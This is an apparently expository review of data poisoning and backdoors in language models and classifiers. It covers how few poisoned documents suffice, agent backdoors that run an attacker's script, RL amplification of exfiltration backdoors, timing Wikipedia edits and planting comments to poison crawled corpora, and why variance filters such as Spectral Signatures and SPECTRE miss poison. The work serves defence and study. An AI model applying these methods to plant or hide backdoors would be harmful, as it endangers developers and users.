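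Clean data may dilute the poison so little because of how training weights examples. Each example's gradient has weight η/b, the step size divided by the batch size, so m poisoned documents have a total weight of m · η/b over a whole run, regardless of the size of the corpus. Clean documents could undo the poison's effect, but hardly any contain the trigger. This account is rough because developers choose different step sizes and batch sizes for larger models. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset some of the dilution.

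Damage to a model's general quality, by contrast, depends on the poisoned share of the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* found that perplexity on clean text rose approximately as a power law in that share. If the loss is smooth and training reaches its minimum, the theory predicts damage proportional to the square of the share. Ten times as much clean data with the same amount of poison would then cut the damage by a factor of a hundred. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, but the damage still shrank with the share. So a larger corpus does protect against an attacker who wants to make the model worse at everything.

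### The number in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found that clean data gave little protection in fine-tuning either. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless part of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker intended. A formula fitted to these runs implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, though other formulas might fit as well. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% at every dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000.

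The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. Cutting the step size on GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16 raised the number from 20 to 90. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of training, the clean examples that followed gradually weakened the backdoor, and 100,000 of them removed it almost completely.

The kind of clean data may matter too. Each Llama dataset contained as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and only the number of harmless instructions increased. The experiment shows that adding unrelated clean data doesn't weaken the attack, but it didn't test whether adding many more refusals would.

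*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. A run counted as successful if its attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but it showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a much weaker test of dilution than a hundredfold increase in clean data.

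The thresholds in the two studies differ by a factor of ten or more, so knowing the threshold for one backdoor is little help in predicting another's. In the *SilentCall* runs, clean data helped hide the backdoor, because a model trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones also misbehaved without the trigger and was easy to catch.

### Following a backdoor through post-training

Souly and colleagues tried a simplified form of post-training on the language-switching models, training them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced Pythia's to almost zero. But the researchers chose these examples knowing what the backdoor did, which a real developer would not know. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Both backdoors were also simple, and an attacker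 might want a model to do something more useful than produce gibberish or switch to German.

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour in a more realistic pipeline. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison in the main experiments. They then turned the models into command-line agents with clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent was supposed to issue a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

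With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model reached an attack success rate of 92.7% at the end of the pipeline, and the smaller models reached 51.9% and 13.1%. The largest model's rate had been 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 91.3% after DPO, so the later stages hardly affected it. Right after pretraining, its rate averaged only 30.2%, probably because it had not yet learned the conversation format, so a developer who tested it then would have underestimated the danger.

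In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the malicious command. For the 4-billion-parameter model after all post-training, the table compares this measure with the share of all answers that contain the command.

| Trigger and poisoned share | At least one hit in 32 answers | Share of single answers |
|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.1% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
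| Rare string, 0.1% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Hu and colleagues defend the first measure by arguing that an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care which user falls victim. For one user making one request, the second measure is the relevant one, and a rate of about half is still very high for running an attacker's code.

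Comparing the two columns also shows that the backdoor's hits were concentrated on a minority of prompts. If every answer to a prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of a hit, 44% of prompts would produce at least one hit in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

The last row comes from a single training run and represents about 22 malicious answers out of 32,000, spread over 14 of the 1,000 prompts. The same tasks without the trigger produced none, so a weak backdoor probably survived.

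### Does the number stay constant for agents?

The agent experiments seem to contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents with five combinations of model size and trigger, and the attack never succeeded. In the runs that varied the poison rate, lowering it from 0.1% to 0.0005% reduced the success rate with the rare string from 20.0% to 1.4%. (The 20.0% comes from one of the three models behind the 10.5% average.)

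However, the researchers kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens when they lowered the poisoning rate, so the number of poisoned documents fell too, from roughly 500,000 to 2,500. The claim that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents is about adding clean data. It doesn't imply that every behaviour needs the same number.

Document counts are also unreliable for comparing the two studies, because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens in the gibberish experiments and about 200 in the agent experiments. So 2,500 of the shorter documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably planted the gibberish backdoor, yet the agent's backdoor hardly ever worked. Either the agent's behaviour is harder to learn or it is harder to preserve through post-training, and the experiments do not show which.

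Hu and colleagues ran a small direct test in which, as in the gibberish experiments, the number of poisoned documents stayed fixed while the corpus grew. They used 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string. The success rate was 0.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion. These rates should be similar if an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents, and should fall steadily if it needs a constant share, unless larger models are more susceptible. Neither pattern fits well, but each figure comes from one run, and results varied widely between seeds. Success rates for three 4-billion-parameter models with 0.1% poison ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. It remains unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed for an agent backdoor stays constant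 as the corpus grows.

The attacker's skill also matters. Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two styles, and with the same amount of poison, one style reached 92.7% and the other 3.2%. One attack's failure with 250 documents is therefore weak evidence that no attacker could succeed with that many.

### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

Later training can also strengthen a backdoor, as Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's small commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models would occasionally send a user's question to the attacker's server and use the reply. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. They then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data, rewarding correct answers. Because the server returned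 correct answers, attempts that consulted it scored higher, and reinforcement learning made them more common.

Qwen3-8B never contacted the server during the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it did so on nearly every training question. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98%, although three repeat runs ended between 40% and 65%. On questions from other datasets, the rates were about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku. Testing for the backdoor only before reinforcement learning would have revealed almost nothing.

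A version with a trigger needed only 30 poisoned examples for Qwen and 9 for Haiku. On triggered questions from other datasets, Qwen contacted the server about 30% of the time and Haiku about 73%. Without the trigger, Qwen never contacted it and Haiku did about 7% of the time.

However, amplification requires a minimum amount of poison. Another Qwen model with less poison in its fine-tuning data showed no amplification after the same 600 steps. Lai and colleagues say 2% of that model's data was poisoned, but elsewhere they say the share in their experiments was below 1%, so the minimum is unclear.

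The attacker could also use the server to teach the model other behavior. In one experiment, the server added insecure code to its correct answers. Qwen then wrote insecure code on 72% of new coding prompts when its fine-tuning data had contained 300 poisoned examples, on 26% with 80, and on 2% with none. These figures include only answers that Qwen wrote without contacting the server.

The attack depends on conditions that many developers could prevent. The training environment must allow outside connections, and the server must stay reachable throughout. In the experiments, the server also had the answer to every training and test question, because the questions all came from public datasets. Lai and colleagues themselves call the attack hard to use in practice. Reinforcement learning also amplifies only behaviour that earns a higher reward, so it would tend to suppress a backdoor that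 made the model's answers worse during training.

### How much of the web can an outsider change?

Poisoning 250 documents is far easier than poisoning 500,000. Wikipedia was the first text source for which anyone worked out how to poison it in practice. Carlini and colleagues showed that its official snapshots copy articles in a fixed order at a predictable pace, so a vandal can time an edit to land just before an article is copied. They estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, a figure Zhang and colleagues call conservative. If Wikipedia made up the same share of a 260-million-document corpus as it does of Dolma 3, that would be about 11,000 documents.

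Carlini and colleagues also found that replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the LAION-400M dataset, made an image model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two image datasets and found none.

Attackers have much more room to plant text in comment sections than on Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues' estimated survival rates imply that about 4% of planted comments would reach the corpus. Getting 250 poisoned documents in would then take about 6,300 comments, which is feasible with automated posting. Getting 2,500 in would take 63,000 comments, and 500,000 would take almost 13 million. These figures assume that the crawler visits the pages and that the sites accept the comments. Advertisements turned out to be useless because their text doesn't appear in the version of the page that crawlers save.

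But comments are much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiments. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain roughly 12,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. The result for 250 documents therefore doesn't show that 250 comments would work.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comment-style poison, which praised one brand over a competitor and used no trigger. When 0.001% of tokens were poison, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the promoted brand in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning shrank this gap from 11.2 points to 2.3. Even with 0.1% poison, the gap after fine-tuning was only 2.6 points. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models than from smaller ones, although larger models had the stronger backdoors in the agent experiments. This may be because clean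 examples that affect how a model answers ordinary questions can also change a preference that has no trigger.

Data preparation can also destroy some kinds of poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues simulated this step and found that it removed the poison for gibberish and prompt-repeating attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. The gibberish attack, which is the one best documented to work with little poison, might therefore fail against a developer who rewrites the corpus.

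## Does low average error rule out a backdoor?

The theorems about robust training bound clean risk, which is the expected loss on clean data. A low clean risk limits a backdoor only to the extent that the trigger appears in clean data.

Suppose a backdoored model matches a clean one on every input without the trigger. A share p of clean inputs happen to contain the trigger, and each failure on them adds 1 to the loss. Then

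excess clean risk = p · (failure rate on triggered inputs)

A theorem that keeps the excess below B therefore keeps the failure rate below B/p. This limit is useful when the trigger is common but almost useless when it is rare. If one clean input in a million contains the trigger, a model that fails on every input with the trigger has an excess clean risk of 0.000001. Sever's bound for convex losses at 1% contamination, with its constants set to 1, is 0.1, which is 100,000 times as large.

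### A weight that clean data never use

In the extreme case p is zero, and a small classifier shows what happens then. Its input consists of some ordinary features x and one last coordinate z, which is zero on all clean data. The made-up word "zorbelline" in the spam filter was a feature of this kind. The classifier computes a score and a loss for each example with label y = +1 or −1:

s = w·x + u·z

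loss = log(1 + e^(−y·s))

On clean data, z = 0, so the term u·z is zero and clean risk doesn't depend on u. Models with u = 0 and u = 8 therefore have the same clean risk.

Now the attacker takes inputs that the clean weights score at −4, sets z to 1 and labels them +1. If training handles one example at a time with step size η, each poisoned example raises u by

η / (1 + e^(u − 4))

When η = 0.1 and the clean data keep w in place, u reaches 4 after about 50 poisoned examples and 8 after about 630. At u = 8, the trigger turns a score of −4 into +4, so the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 98%. Clean examples don't change u, so in this model the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

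This is consistent with Sever's theorem. The clean gradients are zero along u, so they satisfy both regularity conditions in that direction. When w is at its best clean value, every value of u gives a critical point of the clean risk, and the theorem allows Sever to return any of them. The stronger guarantee about the parameters requires the clean loss to curve upwards in every direction, but it is flat along u.

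Sever's filter probably wouldn't remove the poison either. It looks for large gradients after training, because outliers normally need them to cancel the gradients of the clean data. The clean data has no gradient along u, so the poisoned examples don't need large ones. Once u is 8, the model fits the poisoned examples well, and their gradients are about 2% of what they would be if the model were completely wrong about them.

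In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for linear models with a penalty on large weights. If the attacker knows a direction in which clean data have no component, a single poisoned example of moderate size can plant a backdoor, and the poisoned model gives the same output as a clean one on every clean input. The attacker sets off the backdoor by adding a multiple of the poisoned example to the input. If clean data do have a component in that direction, the attack still works, but the poisoned example must be much larger, and the size required grows with the size of the training set. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a defender could detect the poisoned example.

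Few parameters in a neural network are as isolated as u. A language model processes a strange string with mostly the same weights as any other text, so clean training does constrain its response somewhat. The example shows that a clean-risk theorem can hold even when a model has a backdoor, but it can't show how much the theorem limits a backdoor in a particular network.

### How small a shift a variance test can miss

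The filter reacts to excess variance in any direction, so it might still catch a backdoor. The following numbers are an illustration derived from the eigenvalue lemma, which relates an undetected shift in the mean to the variance it adds. They are not a published result.

Let σ be the largest standard deviation of clean gradients in any direction. Outliers that all lie a distance m away in one direction add about εm² to the variance there and move the mean by εm. Take ε to be 1.6 millionths, the share of the training tokens that 250 poisoned documents made up for the largest model Souly and colleagues trained. To add a single σ² to the variance, the outliers would have to lie

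m = σ/√ε ≈ 790σ

from the clean mean. They would then move the mean by about 0.0013σ. The lemma promises an error of order σ√ε, and 0.0013σ is what that comes to, so the estimate is as good as the theorem says.

Such a small error is harmless where the clean loss is steeply curved. As the poison moves the parameters, the clean gradients begin to pull them back, and the drift stops when the two effects balance, at a distance equal to the shift in the gradient divided by the curvature. If the curvature is a hundred thousand times smaller, the parameters drift a hundred thousand times as far. Where the clean gradients are zero, the drift continues for as long as the poisoning does. Over the 65,000 steps of the hypothetical pretraining run, a shift of 0.0013σ per step adds up to about 82σ, which is as far as the model would move in 82 steps if the average gradient had length σ and always pointed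 the same way.

A real attacker couldn't use this whole allowance. If the effective dimension of the gradients is about 100, as rough estimates suggest, a typical clean gradient has a length of about 10σ, so a simple length check would flag one of 790σ. But poison with gradients of length 10σ would add only 0.00016σ² to the variance, too little for any filter with an allowance of order σ² to detect. Outliers of that length add a full σ² only when they make up 1% of the data. The poison's total push over the run would be about 1σ, and whether this is enough to plant a backdoor depends on the step size and the network.

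A filter given the clean variance in each direction could do better. If clean gradients had a standard deviation of 0.001σ along the poisoned direction, the same poison would multiply the variance there by about 160. This is a reason to rescale the data before filtering, or to filter the features a model has learned instead of its raw gradients.

There is a published theorem about small pushes that accumulate, for the setting where other people's machines compute the gradients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, considered aggregation rules that treat each step separately, such as Krum and the trimmed mean. Malicious workers can hide a small push within the noise of the honest gradients and repeat it at every step. For strongly convex losses, the final excess loss can then be at least of order

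a · σ_tot² / μ

where a is the malicious share of workers, σ_tot² is the variance of an honest gradient summed over all coordinates, and μ is the curvature. The error has no upper limit as the curvature approaches zero.

Their remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients. Averaging reduces the noise in the honest workers' gradients, so a persistent bias from malicious workers becomes visible. This works only if the same workers are malicious throughout. If the malicious group can change at every step, no algorithm reaches the optimum. Poisoned pretraining documents are closer to the case where the group changes, because shuffling scatters them across machines and steps. Karimireddy and colleagues regard backdoors as a separate problem from the attacks they analyse.

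### Networks that learn their own features

The small classifier already had a feature for the trigger, but neural networks can learn one during training. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how much learning such a feature helps the attacker. Using two classes of Gaussian data, they added a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class and gave those examples the other class's label. They compared a linear classifier with one that also had a single quadratic feature.

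In both models the poison changes clean accuracy only by an amount of order π², while attack success rises in proportion to π. At 1% poison, accuracy on clean data is therefore a poor alarm. The models differ in how strong the trigger must be when poison is rare:

- linear classifier: α grows like 1/π^(1/2)
- with the quadratic feature: α grows like 1/π^(1/4)

The attack works better on the quadratic model because the poison makes the model use the extra feature, which then responds to the square of the trigger. On Gaussian data fitted to images of threes and eights, with 1% poison and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the feature and 15% without it.

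Variance filters look for the variance that poison adds, which is proportional to π · α². For the linear classifier, this product is the same for every successful attack, so rarer poison is no harder to detect. With the quadratic feature, the product shrinks in proportion to √π as the poison gets rarer. If the attacker cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 and makes the trigger ten times as strong, the attack works as well as before but adds only a hundredth of the variance.

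Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents, but it explains only part of that finding. With a fixed number of poisoned examples and 20 times as much clean data, their model requires a trigger about twice as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues did not need a stronger one. The analysis also fixes the quadratic feature in the direction that suits the trigger best. When Seddik and Seddik trained the direction too, it reached 60% to 95% of the best possible alignment.

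### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a backdoor is possible. They consider a learner that picks a classifier from a fixed class by minimising errors on the training data, and assume that some classifier in the class, h*, labels everything correctly. The attacker applies a patch to some inputs without changing their true label, then adds them to the training set with the wrong label.

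Their central quantity is the memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all irrelevant to clean data, that classifiers in the class can label in any combination while still agreeing with h* on clean data with probability 1. A backdoor attack of this kind can succeed if and only if the class can memorise at least one set of patched inputs in this way. A capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

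If the data occupy only s of a linear classifier's d input dimensions, the classifier's spare capacity is at least d − s. The classifier with the unused coordinate z is the case d − s = 1. The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused, because a random direction works with high probability if d is large enough compared with s. Manoj and Blum show that certain linear classifiers have no spare capacity when the clean data fill a solid convex region. More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when the data cover the whole input space, because their output can change at a few isolated points without affecting the average error.

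The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of order

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / (attack's failure rate)

where δ is the probability that the attack does not work as planned. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with 100 features it is about 100, so an attack that fails on 5% of triggered inputs takes on the order of 2,000 examples. The size of the clean dataset does not appear in the formula.

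This was a theoretical precedent, four years earlier, for the experimental finding that 250 documents are enough at several model sizes. But the formula can't predict the number 250. Large networks usually have a VC dimension at least as large as their number of parameters, which would put the estimate in the billions. The theorem guarantees that this many examples are enough, but far fewer may also work.

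### Attacks on one chosen input

Learning theorists have also analysed attackers who know which input the model will be tested on and poison the training data to make the model fail on that input. A targeted attacker's goal is closer to this than to raising the average error over all inputs.

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proved that learning remains possible if the number of examples the attacker can change grows more slowly than the training set. The simplest defence is to train on a small random sample. If the attacker can change b of n examples, the developer draws √(n/b) of them. If the attacker can change 100 of a million examples, the sample has 100 examples, and the chance that it contains any poison is at most 1%, provided the attacker does not know the draw in advance. The drawback is that the model is not trained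 on the other 999,900 examples.

If the budget is a fixed share η of the data, the error need not go to zero, and in the worst case it can approach one. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, found the best achievable error when some classifier in the class is perfect. It is of order

VC dimension · η

With a VC dimension of 100 and 0.01% of the data poisoned, the formula gives about 1%. For a network with 13 billion parameters, it gives far more than 100% even if only 0.00016% of the data is poisoned, so it provides no guarantee.

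Language is harder than this, because no model can predict the next word perfectly. Hanneke and colleagues showed that in such cases the attacker can at least double the error of any learner that doesn't use randomness. For example, a learner might predict the next toss of a fair coin by choosing the side that has come up more often. After a million tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about a thousand, so an attacker who knows the next toss can usually make the opposite side the majority by changing a thousand past tosses. The learner is then nearly always wrong, although random guessing would have been right half the time.

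Making a learner's probability of predicting heads change gradually with the data can protect it. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that randomised learners can keep the excess error to about √(VC dimension · η), and that no learner can do substantially better in the worst case. In the example with a VC dimension of 100, the limit rises from about 1% to about 10%.

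These theorems still don't fully cover backdoors. They assume that the attacker knows the test input but can't alter it, and that the input comes from the clean distribution. The error is the share of such inputs on which an attack could succeed. Inputs with a rare trigger make up almost none of that distribution, so the bound can hold even if the model fails on every one of them. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody therefore treat backdoors as poisoning combined with a test-time attack, and they don't analyse that combination.

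### Can weight decay or limited capacity help?

The examples so far rely on parameters that nothing pulls back, and weight decay supplies a pull. It adds a penalty of λu²/2 to the average loss, which draws u towards zero. In the small classifier, with a share ε of the examples poisoned, u settles where

λ · u = ε / (1 + e^(u − 4))

The trigger doesn't flip the answer if u stays below 4, which requires the developer to set λ to at least ε/8. With 0.01% poison, a λ of 0.0000125 is enough. With a fixed λ, the attack also depends on the poisoned share again, so adding clean data weakens the backdoor.

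The penalty would also limit the weight of a genuine word that occurs in 0.01% of messages, so the developer would give up learning from features that rare. The attacker can respond to the penalty by making the trigger stronger where the input allows it. Multiplying z by ten multiplies the λ the developer needs by a hundred. In experiments on ordinary test inputs, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody found that neither this kind of penalty nor dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the input, helped against targeted poisoning.

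Limiting a model's capacity can expose an attack as well as prevent it. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the clean data with a margin γ and the trigger moves inputs by at most γ. Manoj and Blum proved that if the developer caps the length of the weight vector at 1/γ, no permitted classifier can fit both the clean data and enough poisoned examples with the required margin. The training loss then stays above zero, which alerts the developer. Language models never reach zero loss even on clean text, so a nonzero loss would not reveal an attack. Their developers also want the spare capacity, because a useful model has to remember facts that appear in only a few documents.

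### Counting triggered inputs

The more direct reply is to include triggered inputs with correct answers in the target distribution, so that their share of it, p, is no longer close to zero. Suppose the theorem's bound is B = 0.0013, which is √ε for ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ with the other constants set to 1. For the theorem to guarantee a failure rate below 10% on triggered inputs, those inputs must make up at least 1.3% of the distribution. The theorem also requires clean training examples from this new distribution, so the developer has to know the trigger, or at least the family it belongs to.

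Manoj and Blum developed a version of this idea for a known family of patches. Their robust loss counts an example as an error if any patch in the family makes the classifier answer wrongly:

robust loss = average over examples of [ 1 if some permitted patch causes a wrong answer, otherwise 0 ]

A backdoored model has a high robust loss even when its clean risk is zero. Under this loss, fitting the poisoned data also conflicts with fitting the clean data, because a low loss on a clean example requires the right answer on all its patched versions, while a low loss on a poisoned example requires the wrong answer on one of them. Given enough data and a way to minimise the robust loss, the developer either obtains a classifier without the backdoor or finds that the loss stays high, which means the training set is corrupt. In trials on handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the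 share of poisoned data, and models with a low robust training loss also had a low robust test loss.

They then asked whether a developer could get such a classifier without finding the poisoned examples. Under their assumptions, learning the classifier and filtering out the poison are nearly equivalent tasks. If an algorithm can remove enough poison while keeping almost all the clean data, minimising the robust loss on the remaining data gives a classifier that resists every permitted patch. Conversely, an algorithm that learns such a classifier when a share 2α of its training data are outliers can be used to filter a training set with a share α of outliers, for α up to one sixth.

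Robust statistics filters solve an easier problem, since they are allowed to leave in outliers that barely shift the mean, including ones that could create a backdoor. The equivalence also depends on knowing the permitted patches. For images, the developer can define these as all changes below a certain size. But a trigger in text may be any rare phrase, a file path or a topic of conversation, and nobody has a complete list. Manoj and Blum add that their theorems do not automatically extend to deep networks, because VC dimension does not explain how well these networks generalise.

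### Attacks that the average does catch

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to raise its clean risk, so a bound on clean risk limits the damage this attacker can do. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever against attacks of this kind, without triggers, on a spam classifier. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, filtering prevented most of the damage.

The same bound gives some protection to large groups of inputs. If a theorem guarantees that excess clean risk is below 0.01, an attacker who targets a tenth of all inputs and leaves the rest unharmed can raise the average loss on the targeted inputs by at most 0.1. For a group that makes up a thousandth of the inputs, the limit is 10, which is too high to constrain most classifiers.

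## What happened when statistical filters were tried against poisoning?

A filter can look for outliers among a network's features instead of its gradients. Features are the lists of numbers that the layers of a trained network produce when it processes an input. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed this in 2018 as a way to find backdoored images, and called the method Spectral Signatures. They wanted to remove enough poison for the backdoor to disappear, which was a more ambitious aim than the filter's original one. The theorems on robust means allow outliers to stay in the data if they barely shift the average.

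### Spectral Signatures

Poisoned images that look ordinary as pixels can still stand out in the network's learned features. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives the usual explanation. The trigger appears in all the poisoned examples, so the network learns to associate it with the attacker's label. As it does, the features of the poisoned examples become more similar to one another than to those of clean examples with the same label. Those features then shift in a common direction, which a variance filter can detect.

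Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, set out the algorithm as follows, with R(x) for the features of example x:

1. Train the network on all the data, poison included.
2. Compute R(x) for every example and subtract the average R̄.
3. Find v, the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples the developer expects, and retrain the network on the rest.

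Spectral Signatures scores examples as Sever does, but with features in place of gradients. It runs the procedure only once, whereas Sever repeats it until the variance is low enough.

For images, Tran, Li and Madry looked for outliers within each label separately, which helps a lot. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images labelled "deer", they make up only 0.5% of the dataset but about 5% of the images with that label.

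The theorem behind the method needs the features to be spectrally separable. With μ for the mean of all the features and ε for the poisoned share, there has to be a distance t such that

- P( |(R(x) − μ) · v| > t ) < ε for clean examples, and
- P( |(R(x) − μ) · v| < t ) < ε for poisoned examples.

At 5% poison, a cut-off at t would then catch more than 95% of the poisoned examples and lose fewer than 5% of the clean ones. Tran, Li and Madry proved that this holds if the means of the clean and poisoned features are far enough apart. The variance formula behind the eigenvalue lemma gives a rough estimate of the distance needed. If the means are a distance Δ apart, the poisoned examples add about εΔ² to the variance along the line between them. That line becomes the direction of greatest variance only if εΔ² exceeds roughly σ², the largest variance of the clean features, so Δ has to exceed about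 σ/√ε. This threshold is 3.2σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 6.3σ when 2.5% is.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, reran Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10. In their main experiments, the attacker added a trigger to pictures of trucks and labelled them as deer. With a one-pixel trigger and 500 poisoned images, the backdoored network classified 94.2% of triggered trucks as deer. Spectral Signatures removed 471 of the 500 images, and after retraining the attack success rate was 0.4%. With 250 poisoned images, it removed only 103, and the success rate fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it removed only clean images, and the success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4%.

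As the number of poisoned images fell, the defence failed while the attack still worked. Halving that number halves the variance the images add, but going from 500 to 250 lowered the attack's success rate by only about five percentage points. Accuracy on clean images was between 92.5% and 93.5% in all these runs, so it could not be used to tell which networks had a backdoor.

### SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues found that the poisoned examples were usually still separable from the clean ones, but in a direction where the clean features vary little. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 2.5% of the examples are poisoned and lie 15 units out along the second direction. The poisoned examples raise the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 6.5, but the variance in the first is 100. Spectral Signatures scores examples along the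 direction with the most variance, so it uses the first, where poisoned and clean examples look the same. If the developer rescales the features beforehand so that the clean ones have variance 1 in every direction, the second direction has the most variance, about 6.5, and the poison is easy to find.

This rescaling, called whitening, is the remedy that robust statistics suggests for data with an unknown covariance, and it runs into the familiar difficulty that the developer has to estimate the clean covariance from poisoned data. SPECTRE, the defence that Hayase and colleagues built, uses the robust covariance estimator of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues for this. Each image had 4,096 features, and at 5% contamination the estimator's guarantee would need about d²/ε² ≈ 7 billion images, ignoring constants, where a class has 5,000. SPECTRE therefore works in a smaller space:

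1. Keep only the k directions in which the features vary most.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean features robustly, and whiten all the features with them.
3. Score each example with the quantum entropy score of Dong, Hopkins and Li, which looks along many directions at once.
4. Remove the highest scores, again 1.5 times as many as there are poisoned images, and retrain.

No fixed k worked in every experiment. With k = 20, the defence removed none of the poison in at least one experiment, and with k = 100 it removed as little as 4%. SPECTRE therefore tries a range of values and keeps the one that gives the highest average score after whitening, because poison should stand out most when the covariance estimate excludes it. In the same experiments, choosing k this way always removed at least 87% of the poison. The rule also identified the class under attack whenever the backdoor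 worked on more than a third of triggered images.

The table gives attack success rates for trucks labelled as deer.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
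| Faint stripes | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE also worked in cases where the poisoned images really did look like deer, so a person checking the labels would notice nothing. With 125 poisoned images of one such kind, the attack worked 84.3% of the time. Spectral Signatures removed one of these images, while SPECTRE removed all 125. With only 15 poisoned images, SPECTRE usually found none, but attacks that small didn't work either.

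Robust estimation greatly improved the method's results here. Of the 250 poisoned images with the stripe trigger, the scoring removed 2 without whitening, 105 when the researchers whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 248 when they used the robust covariance. This is probably the best evidence that algorithmic robust statistics can help against backdoors as well as general damage.

The researchers gave every defence the true number of poisoned images, which a developer would not know, although they report that SPECTRE's performance wasn't sensitive to how many images it removed.

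### Other classes, other datasets, prepared attackers

SPECTRE's results were less consistent when Hayase and colleagues changed which class they mislabelled as which. It always cut the attack's success rate to 7.5% or less when the trigger was one pixel, but it sometimes failed when the trigger was three pixels. When 500 aeroplanes were labelled "truck", SPECTRE removed 374 of them, and the remaining 126 were enough to give the attack a 57.6% success rate, down from 99.5%. When 125 dogs were labelled "cat", it removed only one poisoned image, and the success rate rose from 53.3% to 66.8%. None of the defences they compared did well in that case. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images in a layer before the one whose features they used.

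Choosing a better layer may not solve this. *FLARE* (2024) plotted the features of 2,000 images, a tenth of them poisoned, at shallow, middle and deep layers of a network. For some attacks, poisoned and clean images were clearly separated in the shallow and middle layers, but for one of these the gap faded in deeper layers. Another attack produced no visible gap at most layers. Results also vary with the data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tried SPECTRE on networks trained on small synthetic summaries of a dataset. SPECTRE separated the poison on pictures of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and on a third dataset its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%.

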